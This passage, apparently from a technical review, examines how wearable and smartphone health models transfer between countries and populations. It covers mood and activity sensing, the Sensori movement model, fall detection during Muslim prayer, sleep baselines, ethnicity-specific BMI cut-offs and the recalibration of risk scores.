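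The model could also score well by recognising whose phone it was. Suppose two students each send 100 reports, and one is in a negative mood in 40 of them and the other in 5. A model gives all of a student's reports the same probability of negative mood, with a higher probability for the first student. Pairing each of the 45 negative reports with each of the 155 others makes 6,975 pairs. The model ranks 3,800 correctly and 300 incorrectly. The other 2,875 pairs each contain two reports from the same student, so they are ties and count as half. The AUROC is 0.75, although the model cannot detect when either student's mood changes.

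Phone data makes this much easier for a model. Features based on Wi-Fi signals were among the five most important in every country, and the strength of the surrounding networks can easily identify a particular bedroom. The AUROC of 0.98 in Mexico, from a group of 20 students, is especially hard to take at face value.

*Learning About Social Context from Smartphone Data* (Mäder, Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez, 2023) shows that scores can stay high under a stricter split between training and test data. The researchers trained only on the earlier half of each tested student's reports, and still predicted whether students were alone with an AUROC above 0.90 in every country. Leakage of future reports into the training data therefore can't explain the result. However, the model may still have learned mainly which students are usually alone. Testing this would require calculating the AUROC separately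 for each student, so that recognising the student could not raise the score.

### Activities: compare the visitor with the local model

*Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing* (Assi, Kun and colleagues, 2023) used data from 637 students in Denmark, Italy, Mongolia, Paraguay and the UK. The task was to identify which of 12 activities a student was doing, such as sleeping, eating, studying, shopping or attending a class. Without personal data, the model trained in Italy had an AUROC of 0.71 there, 0.69 in Denmark, 0.67 in the UK, and 0.62 in both Mongolia and Paraguay. Taken alone, these scores might suggest that the model fails far from home.

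But Mongolia's own model also scored only 0.62 there, and Paraguay's scored 0.59 at home. A developer in either country would have gained nothing by replacing the Italian model with a local one. Mongolian and Paraguayan students' activities were harder to recognise from these sensors, whichever country's data the model was trained on. The Italian model was also trained on far more reports, which may have partly made up for the differences between countries.

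The same comparison is possible for models trained on four countries and tested in the fifth:

| Country tested | Own country, no personal data | Other four, no personal data | Own country, some personal data | Other four, some personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Mongolia | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| UK | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Denmark | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
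| Paraguay | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Without personal data, the foreign models were on average less than one point worse than the local ones, and in Denmark they were better. With personal data, the losses ranged from 3 points in Denmark to 16 in Italy. Assi and colleagues cut every country's data to the size of the smallest set to give each country equal influence. They point out that this discarded much of the data from countries with larger sets, which may explain why Italy and Mongolia lost the most.

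The clues that identify an activity also varied by country, though walking looked much the same in all five because the phone detects steps. Use of health and fitness apps was one of the best clues to sport in the three European countries, but not in Mongolia or Paraguay. Entertainment apps helped to identify "watching something" only in Europe, perhaps because students elsewhere used other services or another screen. Time of day is a useful clue to eating, but the evening peak came before six o'clock in Mongolia and at six or later in the other four countries. A developer could expect a rule based on steps to work better in a new country than one based on app categories or time of day.

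### Company: a clearer effect of geography

Whether a student was alone was easier to predict than mood when the model had no data on that student. This makes the study by Mäder and colleagues a better test of how well models transfer between countries, because a model has to predict well in its own country before its performance can drop in another. The table shows AUROCs without personal data and the highest AUROC that any single foreign country's model achieved.

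| Country tested | Share of reports "alone" | Own country's model | Best foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 69% | 0.67 | 0.62 (Italy) |
| Italy | 65% | 0.67 | 0.60 (UK) |
| Paraguay | 55% | 0.75 | 0.63 (Mongolia) |
| Denmark | 50% | 0.68 | 0.60 (Italy) |
| Mongolia | 25% | 0.76 | 0.58 (Italy) |

In every country, even the best model trained in another country did worse than the local model. Across all 20 pairs of countries, models trained elsewhere averaged an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.71 for local models. Training on four countries together helped. These pooled models were only about 3 points worse than the local ones in Denmark and the UK, but almost 13 points worse in Mongolia. Some of the estimates are unreliable, especially those for Paraguay, where only 24 students had enough data and the AUROC had a standard deviation of 14 points across repeated runs. The gap in Mongolia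 is more convincing because it is based on 138 students.

Mongolian students reported being with their families more than 60% of the time, which is probably why they so rarely reported being alone. A phone that stays at home all evening is therefore weaker evidence in Mongolia that its owner is alone.

Geographical closeness did not reliably predict how well a model would work in another country. Models from Italy and the UK worked fairly well in each other's countries, but the foreign model that worked best in Paraguay came from Mongolia, and Denmark's model scored only 0.52 in the UK.

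As with the heart-risk scores, the AUROC leaves out part of the error. The researchers also reported an F1 score, which depends on how many moments the model misclassifies at its chosen cut-off. Guessing at random gave an F1 of 50, and always choosing the more common answer gave about 34. Mongolia's model ranked British moments slightly better than Denmark's did, with an AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.52, but its F1 was only 31, compared with 47 for Denmark's. The Mongolian model must have been putting most British moments in one class. A new cut-off based on a modest number of British reports might have corrected much of that error, but it would not have improved the weak ranking.

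### When the task changes and the people stay the same

A model can also become less accurate within the same setting. Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025) recruited 111 students at an Indian university for *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* and had them give a short speech, join a group discussion and do an interview. Sensors on the chest and fingers recorded heart signals and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. After each task, the students answered five questions about how anxious they had felt, and the researchers classed those who scored at least 15 out of 25 as anxious.

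A model trained and tested on the speech had an AUROC of 0.82. When the researchers still tested on the speech but trained on the group discussion, the AUROC fell to 0.61, and when they trained on the interview, it fell to 0.65. The students, the sensors and the country were the same each time. If the discussions had taken place in Denmark and the speeches in India, a developer might have blamed a fall of this size on culture.

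Having the same students in the training and test data also complicates this result. Each student had a single label for the whole speech, so a model trained on some minutes of a student's speech and tested on others could get the right answer by recognising the student's heartbeat. This would often fail on another task, because many students' labels changed. About half were anxious during the speech, but only a quarter were during the discussion. The fall from 0.82 to 0.61 probably reflects both a real difference between the tasks and the loss of this advantage, and the experiment can't show how much is due to each.

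The researchers then added two public datasets from what they call the Global North, one of which included a speech task. When they trained on Indian speeches and tested on the foreign ones, or the reverse, the best AUROC averaged 0.62, about the same as when the task changed within the Indian group. When the task differed as well as the dataset, the average was 0.67. A likely reason for the higher score is that many of these tests used a dataset that contrasts a stressful speech and mental arithmetic with quietly reading magazines, which is an easier distinction than separating anxious from calm speakers.

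Even these modest figures overstate how well the classifiers work, because for each comparison Sahu and colleagues tried five types of classifier on 31 sets of features and highlighted the best result on the test data. With 155 attempts, some will score above 0.5 by luck. The datasets also used different sensors and definitions of anxiety, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the population.

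Other researchers have found similar failures within one country. Meegahapola and colleagues describe a US study in which a method of detecting depression from location data reached an AUROC of 0.82 among students but 0.57 in a national sample. Sahu and colleagues cite another study in which depression models trained on one year's participants did worse on the next year's participants at the same institution. These examples suggest that differences in age, occupation, task or time between training and use can reduce performance as much as a change of country.

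### Sensori in Britain, China and the United States

Mood and company are hard to infer because a phone records only indirect evidence of them. Movement reflects some other facts about a person more directly. In *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026) built a foundation model called Sensori from research-grade wrist sensor recordings. Its data cover 683,617 days from 122,640 participants, a much larger and older group than in the student studies.

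Like SensorFM, Sensori first learned from unlabelled recordings with stretches hidden. The researchers then trained it to give two days from the same person more similar descriptions than days from different people. They used labelled data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to fit readouts, which are simple formulas that turn these descriptions into predictions. They then applied the readouts unchanged to other groups.

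The two largest groups differed considerably in steps and sleep. Participants in the China Kadoorie Biobank took a median of 10,105 steps a day and slept 6.03 hours, compared with 7,938 steps and 6.86 hours in the UK Biobank. The typical Chinese participant would be almost in the top quarter of the British group for steps and well inside the bottom quarter for sleep. A watch that warned anyone who slept less than six hours would alert 18% of the British participants and 49% of the Chinese ones. Comparing averages can't show whether such short sleep is harmful.

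Britain has no single baseline either. The English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, whose participants were somewhat older, recorded a median of 5,440 steps, about 2,500 fewer than in the UK Biobank. That gap is larger than the one between the UK Biobank and China. UK Biobank volunteers tend to be healthier than the general population, so a company that used them as its standard would expect too much activity even from other British people.

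These differences affected some readouts more than others. The table gives the AUROC for sex and the correlation between predicted and actual values for age and body-mass index (BMI).

| Readout fitted in the UK Biobank | UK Biobank | English ageing study | US health survey | China Kadoorie Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUROC) | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.969 |
| Age (correlation) | 0.837 | 0.846 | 0.677 | 0.765 |
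| BMI (correlation) | 0.733 | 0.710 | 0.596 | 0.511 |

The model was not trained on data from anyone in these tests. The test participants from the UK Biobank lived in Scotland, Wales and north-east England, while the training participants came from most of the rest of England.

Sensori's ability to predict sex carried over almost perfectly to China, even though the Chinese participants moved much more. A formula that used only the average and spread of acceleration did little better than chance at telling men from women, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.64. Sensori must have relied on finer patterns in how people move that seem to be similar in both countries.

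BMI carried over less well, with the correlation falling from 0.73 in the British group to 0.51 in the Chinese group. Most of the fall might come from the narrower range of BMI among the Chinese participants, since a correlation tends to be lower in a group whose members are more alike. Only 6.5% of the Chinese participants had a BMI of 30 or more, compared with 19.7% of the British ones, and the middle half of the group covers a range of 4.5 BMI points, compared with 5.4 in the British group. If the typical prediction error were the same in both countries, this difference alone would lower the correlation from 0.73 to roughly 0.58. The rest of the fall may be due to a readout that fits the Chinese participants less well.

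The American result needs a different explanation, because BMI varied more in the US survey than in the UK Biobank. That should have raised the correlation, but it still fell to 0.60. American participants wore a different brand of sensor on the other wrist, and its sleep mode suppressed small movements. The change of equipment may have lowered the correlation more than any difference in how Americans live.

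Sensori was also pretrained on unlabelled recordings from about 80% of the Chinese participants, and only the labels for the readouts were exclusively British. The results therefore support pretraining on movement data from both countries and then using labels from one. They can't show how Sensori would work in India or Nigeria, which supplied neither recordings nor labels. The US is the only country in the study that was absent from pretraining.

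Wang and colleagues also found that a readout fitted to UK participants could identify smokers in the US survey, with an AUROC of 0.844 when they added age, sex and BMI. They did not test the readout on smoking in China, where men's and women's smoking rates differ so much that a formula fitted to British participants would give sex too little weight.

The disease results come only from the UK Biobank. Adding Sensori to basic clinical facts improved the detection of 52 of 102 existing conditions and the prediction of 26 of 87 future ones. The largest gain in predicting future disease was for Parkinson's, where the C-index rose by 0.172, compared with 0.114 for depression. A Parkinson's tremor, like an irregular heartbeat, shows up in the signal itself, whereas depression may appear mainly through sleep and daily routine. A model for depression therefore seems more likely to need local labels.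 Wang and colleagues hope to test disease prediction in China once enough participants have fallen ill.

In Sensori's results, the model's descriptions of two days typically had a similarity of 0.94 if the days came from the same person and 0.61 if they came from different people, where 1 means identical in direction. The second stage of training encouraged this difference, but the result still shows that ordinary movement comes close to identifying a person. This matters for the mood studies because a model could benefit from recognising someone whose data it was trained on. Wang and colleagues prevented this by keeping each person's data entirely in either the training or the test set, but the partially personalised mood models did not have that safeguard.

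### Muslim prayer and the fall detector

Chinese and British participants took different numbers of steps, but both groups walked. A harder case is a movement that hardly anyone in the training data made. Muslim prayer is a good example because it is common, regular and physically distinctive. An observant Muslim prays five times a day. Each prayer has two to four cycles of standing, bowing with the hands on the knees, standing again, kneeling to touch the forehead to the floor, sitting back on the heels and touching the forehead to the floor once more. The obligatory prayers total 17 cycles, or 34 prostrations, a day.

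The 12 activities in the study by Assi and colleagues do not include prayer. Their model has to give every moment one of the 12 labels, so it would mislabel a student who is praying. If the phone was lying on a shelf, "resting" would be a likely label. This matters little in an activity diary, but a similar gap in a fall detector could make the product useless.

A simple fall detector looks for a sequence of events:

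rapid downward movement → impact → change from upright to low or horizontal → stillness

Prostration includes the change of posture and few seconds of stillness that a fall detector looks for. It is normally slow and controlled, so a detector that also requires a hard impact should ignore it. But older people may fall softly, sliding off a bed or sinking down beside a chair, and a developer who wants to catch those falls has to lower the impact threshold. An elderly man who drops the last few inches onto his knees as he prostrates could then set off the alarm.

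Even a low error rate would be a serious problem at 34 prostrations a day. Suppose the detector mistakes 1 in 100 prostrations for a fall. The wearer would get a false alarm about every three days, or 124 a year. If he falls once a year and the detector catches it, only about 1 in 125 alarms would be genuine. His family would soon stop responding, or he would take the watch off to pray.

A developer whose test recordings include no prayer would not see this problem. Prostrations would be missing from both the training and the test data, so the detector could have an excellent AUROC on walking, sitting, climbing stairs and staged falls.

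Fixing this requires recordings of people praying, with each posture labelled as an ordinary activity. The recordings should include older people with stiff knees, who get down and up differently, and people who pray on a chair, not just healthy students who are easy to recruit. The sensor's position also matters. During prostration the hands rest on the floor beside the head, so a watch ends up near the ground while a phone in a trouser pocket stays higher.

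The detector can also use timing to distinguish prayer from a fall. Someone who is praying sits up after a few seconds, goes down once more and then stands or remains seated, whereas someone who has fallen and needs help usually stays down. Waiting half a minute before calling for help would avoid many false alarms with little downside. Switching the detector off at prayer times would be much riskier, because a frail person can fall while getting up from the floor.

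A country-specific model would not necessarily solve the problem. A random sample of British volunteers, for example, would include few observant Muslims, so a model trained on recordings from Lahore could do more to protect a Muslim pensioner in Bradford than one trained on that sample.

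## Is a habit that is common locally also healthy?

Teaching a fall detector to recognise prayer makes it more accurate and carries little risk, because praying isn't a sign of poor health. Sleep is a harder case. A watch that warned anyone who slept less than six hours would alert about half of the Chinese participants in the Sensori study and fewer than a fifth of the British ones. The manufacturer could even out those shares by lowering the Chinese threshold. Whether it should do so depends on whether sleeping so little harms people in China.

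### Two kinds of baseline

A descriptive baseline describes what people in a group do, such as how long adults in Osaka usually sleep. An outcome-based baseline links a reading to people's later health, such as how many of those who sleep five, six or seven hours go on to develop diabetes. A company can calculate a descriptive baseline from its own sensor data, but researchers have to follow people until some of them fall ill to produce an outcome-based one.

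A baseline that describes what is common can differ greatly from one that describes what is healthy. About two-thirds of the men in the China Kadoorie Biobank had smoked regularly, so smoking is normal for men in that group by the first kind of baseline. An app that adapted to this baseline would have no reason to mention a man's smoking, even though it is one of the most harmful things he does.

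A descriptive rule can also hide how healthy a country is. A watch that warns the tenth of wearers who sleep least in each country will warn the same share whether nearly everyone there sleeps badly or well.

Refusing to adapt can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose someone sleeps six hours at night and another hour after lunch, as her neighbours do. A tracker that ignores naps and expects seven hours at night would report a deficit every day, although she sleeps seven hours in total.

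### How much sleep differs between countries

The largest of these sleep comparisons uses data from a sleep-tracking ring made by the Finnish company Oura. Researchers from Oura and the National University of Singapore analysed more than 50 million nights from about 220,000 users in 35 countries. *Country differences in nocturnal sleep variability* (2023) reports that people in Asia fell asleep later and slept up to 45 minutes less than people in other regions.

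According to NUS Medicine's *People in Asia have fewer weekend lie-ins and more variable sleep* (2023), each user contributed 242 nights on average, so a few unusual nights would hardly affect the results. Most users were working adults between 30 and 55, and all had chosen to wear a sleep tracker. The data cover January 2021 to January 2022, when the pandemic was still disrupting work in many countries.

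In *Social dimensions impact individual sleep quantity and quality*, Park, Zhunis and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in 30,082 people who wore Nokia wrist devices in 19 cities across 11 countries. Median time in bed, including time awake, was longest in Finland, at 8 hours, and shortest in Japan, at 6 hours 51 minutes.

Average sleep time depends heavily on how researchers measure it. DW gives two more figures for Japan, 7 hours 22 minutes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and 6.1 hours from the ring data. Japan had the shortest sleep in all three comparisons, but the figures differ by up to an hour and a quarter. A Tokyo office worker whose ring records six and a half hours is above the Japanese average in the ring data but well below the OECD average.

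Park and colleagues also report that national income and two measures of culture explained 63% of the variation in average sleep quantity between 19 cities. Among individuals, however, city of residence explained only about 10% of the variation in sleep quantity and 3% in sleep quality. Even a perfect local average would therefore leave most differences between people unexplained.

Their measure of sleep quality also depends on an outside standard. It combines sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed that a person spends asleep, with how far the person's time in bed is from eight hours. Someone who sleeps soundly for six and a half hours therefore gets a lower score for not staying in bed longer.

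Some of the ring data suggest that these differences are not just a harmless custom. People who sleep less usually have higher sleep efficiency, perhaps because they make the most of the time they have, but people in Asia had both shorter sleep and lower efficiency. NUS Medicine suggests that whatever shortens their sleep, such as anxiety about work, may also make it worse. If they simply needed less sleep, they would have no obvious reason to lie awake more.

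Weekend lie-ins seem to point the other way. Trackers and researchers often treat extra sleep on free days as a sign of sleep debt, and people in Asia had shorter lie-ins than Europeans. Park and colleagues give a common formula:

hours overslept = free-day sleep − (5 × workday sleep + 2 × free-day sleep) / 7

A person who sleeps seven hours on workdays and eight on free days scores about 43 minutes of sleep debt, while someone who sleeps five hours every night scores zero. An app that used this formula alone would find no debt for someone who slept too little all week and also had to get up early on Saturday. The ring study suggests that the use of lie-ins as an indicator of sleep debt may need to be reconsidered.

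### Do countries that sleep less have worse health?

Ou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy sleep durations appear to vary across cultures*, tested whether countries' average sleep predicted their health, after adjusting for income, inequality, latitude and an index of nutrition. They used 353 national averages for 71 countries from 14 comparisons, including their own survey. Countries with shorter sleep didn't have clearly higher rates of diabetes or heart-disease deaths, or shorter lives. They had less obesity, although studies within countries have generally found more obesity among people who sleep less.

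This doesn't show that short sleep is harmless, because a pattern across national averages can differ from the pattern among individuals. Assuming that the two match is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose people average six hours of sleep in one country and eight in another, and that an extra hour would add a year of life in both. If the first country has a better diet that adds two years, life expectancy will be the same in both. The national figures would show no harm from short sleep, but people in the first country would still gain a year by sleeping an hour more. Ou and colleagues warn about this problem. Their nutrition index covers shortages, excess and food security, so it could miss other benefits of a country's diet.

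The data have other weaknesses. Some countries appear as many as 13 times, apparently with the same health figures each time, so the 353 averages are far from independent. Three of the 14 comparisons covered only children, and one of those covered only infants and toddlers. Mixing age groups is less worrying because the countries' rankings were very consistent across the comparisons, but it is still strange to use toddlers' sleep to predict heart disease.

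### The survey in 20 countries

To study individuals, Ou and colleagues surveyed 4,933 adults aged 25 to 60 in 20 countries, about 250 in each. The survey ran during one week around the September equinox, when days are about equally long everywhere. Participants reported when they had gone to bed the night before and when they had got up. The researchers combined answers about depression, overall health and 18 chronic conditions into a health score.

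Average sleep ranged from 6 hours 18 minutes in Japan to 7 hours 52 minutes in France. The main findings were:

- Within countries, longer sleep went with better health up to a turning point, and with worse health beyond it.
- A country's average sleep did not clearly predict its people's health.
- The turning point, which is the amount of sleep that went with the best health, differed between countries.
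- People had better health if their sleep was closer to what they thought their country considered ideal.

Ou and colleagues conclude that sleep needs are flexible and that cultural norms shape them, but their numbers support a weaker conclusion. If they are right, developers have a good reason to set local sleep targets.

The evidence is too imprecise to rule out a link between a country's average sleep and health. Among people in the same country, each extra hour of sleep was associated with a health score 0.09 points higher. Between countries, the estimate was also 0.09 points, apparently per hour as well, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.27, so the result is compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the one within countries. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that 20 countries gave them limited power to detect a difference.

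The differences between countries' turning points are also uncertain. The researchers estimated each country's turning point from about 250 people, but their test seems to treat every participant as a separate measurement of it, which would make the differences look much more certain than they are. The turning points also didn't closely follow local habits. Their correlation with average sleep was 0.30, so average sleep accounted for only about 9% of the variation, and a correlation that large could easily arise by chance in 20 countries.

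In all 20 countries, the turning point was above the average. The published curve for all participants gives an idea of the distance:

health = constant + 0.07 × s − 0.03 × s²

Here s is the number of hours a person slept above their country's average. Health is best at s = 0.07 / (2 × 0.03), or about 1.2 hours, although because the coefficients are rounded, it could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5. If this result is taken at face value, an app using the national average as its target would tell people they had slept enough when they were about an hour short. This is the study's best evidence against using a purely descriptive baseline, including in France.

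The result for cultural ideals is small and has several possible explanations. Adding closeness to the ideal raised the share of variation in health that the model explained from 13.4% to 13.8%. The researchers asked each participant what the local ideal was, so answers could differ within a country. Because the model already accounts for how long people slept, the result depends partly on whether people who slept equally long gave different ideals. Someone who feels tired and unwell may think that other people consider longer sleep ideal. Ou and colleagues also point out that poor health might stop people from getting the sleep their country considers ideal.

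Poor health could also explain much of the link with sleep duration. Health was more strongly related to last night's sleep than to typical sleep, which the researchers take as a sign that people reported last night's sleep more accurately. But the stronger link could also arise because pain or depression can easily shorten a night's sleep, since one short night can't cause a chronic illness. A survey at a single time point can't separate these explanations.

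Self-reports are another problem because people in some countries may misjudge their sleep more than others. Park and colleagues found that the gap between reported and recorded sleep was larger in Japan than in the other countries they compared. Such differences could make the turning points differ between countries even if everybody's sleep needs were the same. The participants also came from online panels that weren't representative of their countries. The researchers dropped body weight from the analysis because so many participants gave implausible heights or weights.

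### Sleep and death in East Asia

Studies that follow people for years provide better evidence about harm. Svensson, Saito and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Sleep Duration With All- and Major-Cause Mortality Among Adults*, combined nine cohorts from Japan, China, Singapore and South Korea. They followed 322,721 adults for an average of about 14 years, during which 33,187 died. To reduce the chance that illness had already changed people's sleep, they left out anyone with a history of cancer or cardiovascular disease and anyone who died in the first five years.

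Death rates were lowest among people who reported sleeping seven hours. They were higher among men and women who reported five hours or less, and among women who reported six. For men overall, six hours was not clearly worse than seven, but men under 65 who reported less than seven hours had a higher death rate. These results suggest that short sleep carries a risk in East Asia even though it is common there.

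The study also casts doubt on importing an eight-hour target. People who slept eight hours died at a higher rate than those who slept seven, even though eight hours meets the US National Sleep Foundation's recommendation. Those who slept ten hours or more had the highest rates, 1.34 times the seven-hour rate in men and 1.48 times in women. Long sleep may be a sign of undiagnosed disease rather than a cause of death, so these figures don't justify waking people earlier.

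A smaller Korean study found no clear harm from short sleep. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Sleep duration and mortality in Korean adults*, followed 34,264 people for up to nine and a half years. People who slept five to six hours had the lowest death rate, 0.91 times that of people who slept seven to eight hours, though the difference could have been due to chance. Those who slept four hours or less had a death rate 1.05 times that of the seven-to-eight-hour group, but this difference disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for how healthy people felt at the start.

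The Korean result is weaker evidence because only 1,028 people died, 102 of them in the group with the shortest sleep. The confidence interval for that group runs from 0.79 to 1.39, so a substantial increase in risk is still possible. The study also combines five and six hours in one category, and six hours may be fine for many people while five is not. Death also isn't the only outcome that matters, since someone who sleeps five hours may live as long as anyone else and still be more likely to crash a car.

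Both studies asked people how long they slept, and Svensson and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate their sleep, especially those who sleep little. A developer should therefore not take seven hours from a questionnaire study as the warning threshold for a ring that measures sleep directly. If people who report seven hours actually sleep six and a half, the ring would warn many people in the group with the lowest death rate.

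Japan's official sleep advice is adapted to the country but doesn't simply endorse what people do. In its *Sleep Guide for Health Promotion 2023*, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2024) advises adults to aim for at least six hours, while accepting that needs vary. In a 2019 survey, 37.5% of men and 40.6% of women slept less than that. The ministry treats this as a problem and wants the share of people who get enough sleep to rise from 54.5% to 60% by 2032.

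In one place, the guide does blur the difference between common and healthy sleep. It cites brain-wave studies as evidence on the optimal length of sleep, but its figures, such as 6.5 hours at age 45, are averages. Its advice to consider whether people wake up feeling rested is more useful for an app. A watch could ask a wearer who regularly sleeps six hours whether she feels rested, and give stronger advice if she doesn't.

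### When adaptation makes the standard stricter

Lowering a sleep target for Japan would make the standard more lenient, but evidence about health outcomes has led to stricter weight standards for many Asian populations. Doctors usually judge weight by body-mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Internationally, overweight starts at 25 and obesity at 30. The obesity cut-off comes from studies of death rates among white people in Europe and the United States.

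Asian people typically have more body fat at a given BMI, and many develop diabetes at a lower BMI. In 2004, a WHO expert consultation considered whether to change the cut-offs. *Appropriate body mass index for Asian populations* reports that the BMI at which risk began to rise varied from 22 to 25 between Asian populations, and the BMI for high risk from 26 to 31. The experts therefore kept the international categories rather than set a single Asian cut-off, and added 23, 27.5, 32.5 and 37.5 as points at which countries might take action.

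Those action points relied largely on measurements of body fat, with little direct evidence on who developed diabetes. In *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk*, Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues (2021) based their cutoffs on diagnoses of the disease. They analysed the medical records of 1,472,819 adults in England who did not have type 2 diabetes at the start. Over a median of 6.5 years, 97,823 were diagnosed with it.

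For each ethnic group, the researchers fitted a curve relating BMI to the rate of new diagnoses, adjusted for age and sex. They then found the BMI at which each other group had the same rate as white people with a BMI of 30, and did the same for a BMI of 25.

| Group | Average BMI | Same diabetes risk as a white person at 30 | Same diabetes risk as a white person at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 26.2 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
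| South Asian | 25.1 | 23.9 | 19.2 |
| Black | 27.1 | 28.1 | 23.4 |
| Chinese | 22.6 | 26.9 | 22.2 |
| Arab | 26.5 | 26.6 | 22.1 |

A descriptive baseline would have produced quite different cut-offs. South Asian participants had an average BMI only 1.1 points lower than white participants, but reached the same diabetes risk at a BMI 6.1 points lower. Their average was already above the 23.9 cut-off. Black participants had a higher average BMI than white participants, so an app that adapted to the average would become more lenient for them, even though their diabetes risk justified a slightly stricter cut-off.

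The findings matter because access to weight-management services in England depends largely on BMI. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues English health guidelines, recommended acting from a BMI of 27.5 in South Asian and Chinese adults. A South Asian man who is 1.70 m tall reaches that at about 79 kg. By the new figures, at 69 kg he already has the same diabetes risk as a white man with obesity. A health app that used the international categories would classify his weight as normal until he reached 72 kg.

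### Objections to the diabetes cut-offs

Caleyachetty and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-offs apply only to diabetes. Cut-offs based on another disease, or on death, could be different. Svensson and colleagues note that a low BMI raises the risk of death more strongly in Asian populations, so a lower weight is not always safer. The South Asian equivalent of a BMI of 25 is 19.2, barely above 18.5, where underweight begins. If an app used both numbers as limits, a person 1.70 m tall would have a healthy range of only 2 kg, from about 53.5 to 55.5 kg.

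People at equal risk may not benefit equally from losing weight. Some of the extra risk may come from genes, diet or where the body stores fat, and the researchers could not say how much each contributes. Reaching the cut-off of 23.9 is therefore a good reason to offer someone a blood test, which is cheap and nearly harmless, but a much weaker reason to tell them to lose weight. An app could use different thresholds for the two messages.

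Subgroups within these broad groups can also differ. All the South Asian subgroups reached the reference risk at a much lower BMI than white people. Among Black participants, Caribbean people and those in the "other" category also did, but people recorded as Black African or Black British did not. Choosing the right unit for such adjustments is a general problem in recalibration.

The cut-offs may not hold outside England. The records don't show whether participants were born there, and the researchers say they can't be sure the results apply to people living in the participants' countries of origin. Some of the difference in recorded diabetes may also come from better detection, if English doctors know that South Asian patients are at high risk and test them sooner. However, a smaller London study with a median follow-up of 19 years also found a low obesity cut-off for South Asians, 25.2.

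Countries and researchers have chosen different BMI cutoffs. Kwon and colleagues used an Asia-Pacific classification in which obesity starts at 25. A Korean woman with a BMI of 26 has obesity by that standard, is between the WHO's first and second action points, and is overweight by the international categories. If an app shows her only the word "obese" or "overweight", she can't see that the label depends on a decision about which risks matter.

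### Three questions for a proposed local baseline

Before adopting a local baseline as a health standard, a developer or health service should ask which health outcome it is linked to, over what period, and in which people. The answers are very different for sleep and weight.

| Proposed standard | Outcome | Period | In whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's average of 6 hours 18 minutes' sleep | None | One night | Members of an online panel in Japan |
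| Sleep close to the local ideal | Self-reported health | None, because both were measured at once | About 250 adults in each of 20 countries |
| About seven hours' reported sleep | Death | About 14 years | East Asian adults with no history of cancer or cardiovascular disease |
| BMI of 23.9 instead of 30 | Diagnosed type 2 diabetes | Median of 6.5 years | South Asian adults in England |

A health target should be based on the outcome the advice is meant to improve. A sleep target based on death rates doesn't show whether a lorry driver will be alert enough to work tomorrow. To set a target for alertness, researchers would need to compare a night's sleep with reaction times or crashes the next day, and the safe amount might be higher.

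The follow-up period has to be long enough for the harm to appear. The analysis also has to allow for illness already present at the start, which is why Svensson and colleagues excluded deaths in the first five years. A developer with only two years of data on a new wearable measure could reasonably claim a link with infections but not with heart disease.

The third question covers how researchers took the readings as well as where people lived. A threshold based on Koreans' questionnaire answers may not suit Koreans monitored by a smart ring. A result from Indian families in Leicester does not automatically apply in Delhi, although it is probably a better starting point than one from white Europeans.

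A baseline that does not satisfy these questions can still be useful for other purposes. Park and colleagues found that people in Spain and Japan had the latest bedtimes. Even if no one has studied whether late nights harm people in Madrid, a company could use the local pattern to decide when to send a bedtime reminder or silence notifications, but it should not use the pattern to tell a wearer that going to bed at one in the morning is good for him.

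## How is a risk model recalibrated to a new population?

A health service that wants to predict an outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years, needs probabilities that are right for its own patients. It rarely has to build a new model to get them, and adapting an existing one usually takes less local data. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviews 70 papers of advice on the subject and notes that more than 300 cardiovascular models with much the same predictors already exist.

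The table lists the possible changes to the model, from smallest to largest. LP is the log-odds that the original model gives a patient, X is a risk factor already in the model, and Z is a new one. Researchers estimate the other symbols from local data.

| Repair | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | Can the ranking of patients change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | γ + LP | 1 | No |
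| Adjust intercept and slope | γ + S × LP | 2 | No, if S is above 0 |
| Re-estimate one weight | γ + S × LP + δ × X | 3 | Yes |
| Add a local predictor | γ + S × LP + β × Z | 3 | Yes |
| Retrain | A new intercept and new weights | All of them | Yes |

### Shifting and stretching the predictions

In the earlier example with halved odds, the correction is to subtract 0.693 from everyone's log-odds, since log(0.5) is −0.693. A patient with a predicted risk of 15% has log-odds of −1.735. Subtracting 0.693 gives −2.428, or a risk of 8.1%. Doctors can then keep their threshold of 10% and treat 85 people instead of 455.

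Researchers estimate the shift by fitting a logistic regression in which only γ can vary. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* describes this method for stroke patients. The 75 cases in the example would give a 95% confidence interval for γ of about −0.93 to −0.46, so the corrected odds could still be about 20% too low or 27% too high.

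Heart-risk scores usually predict the time until a first heart attack or stroke, so they use a different formula:

ten-year risk = 1 − B^exp(LP)

B is the share of people with a standard set of risk factors who stay free of the disease for ten years, and LP now measures how far a patient differs from that standard. In the men's model of coronary disease that Kaptoge and colleagues built for the WHO charts, the standard man is 60, doesn't smoke or have diabetes, and has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and a total cholesterol of 6 mmol/L. Before any regional adjustment, B is 0.954, so his risk is 4.6%. Smoking multiplies exp(LP) by 1.76, so an otherwise identical smoker has a risk of 1 − 0.954^1.76, or 8.0%. If the standard man's risk in another country were 9.2%, researchers would replace 0.954 with 0.908 and keep the same weight for smoking, which would make the smoker's risk 15.6%.

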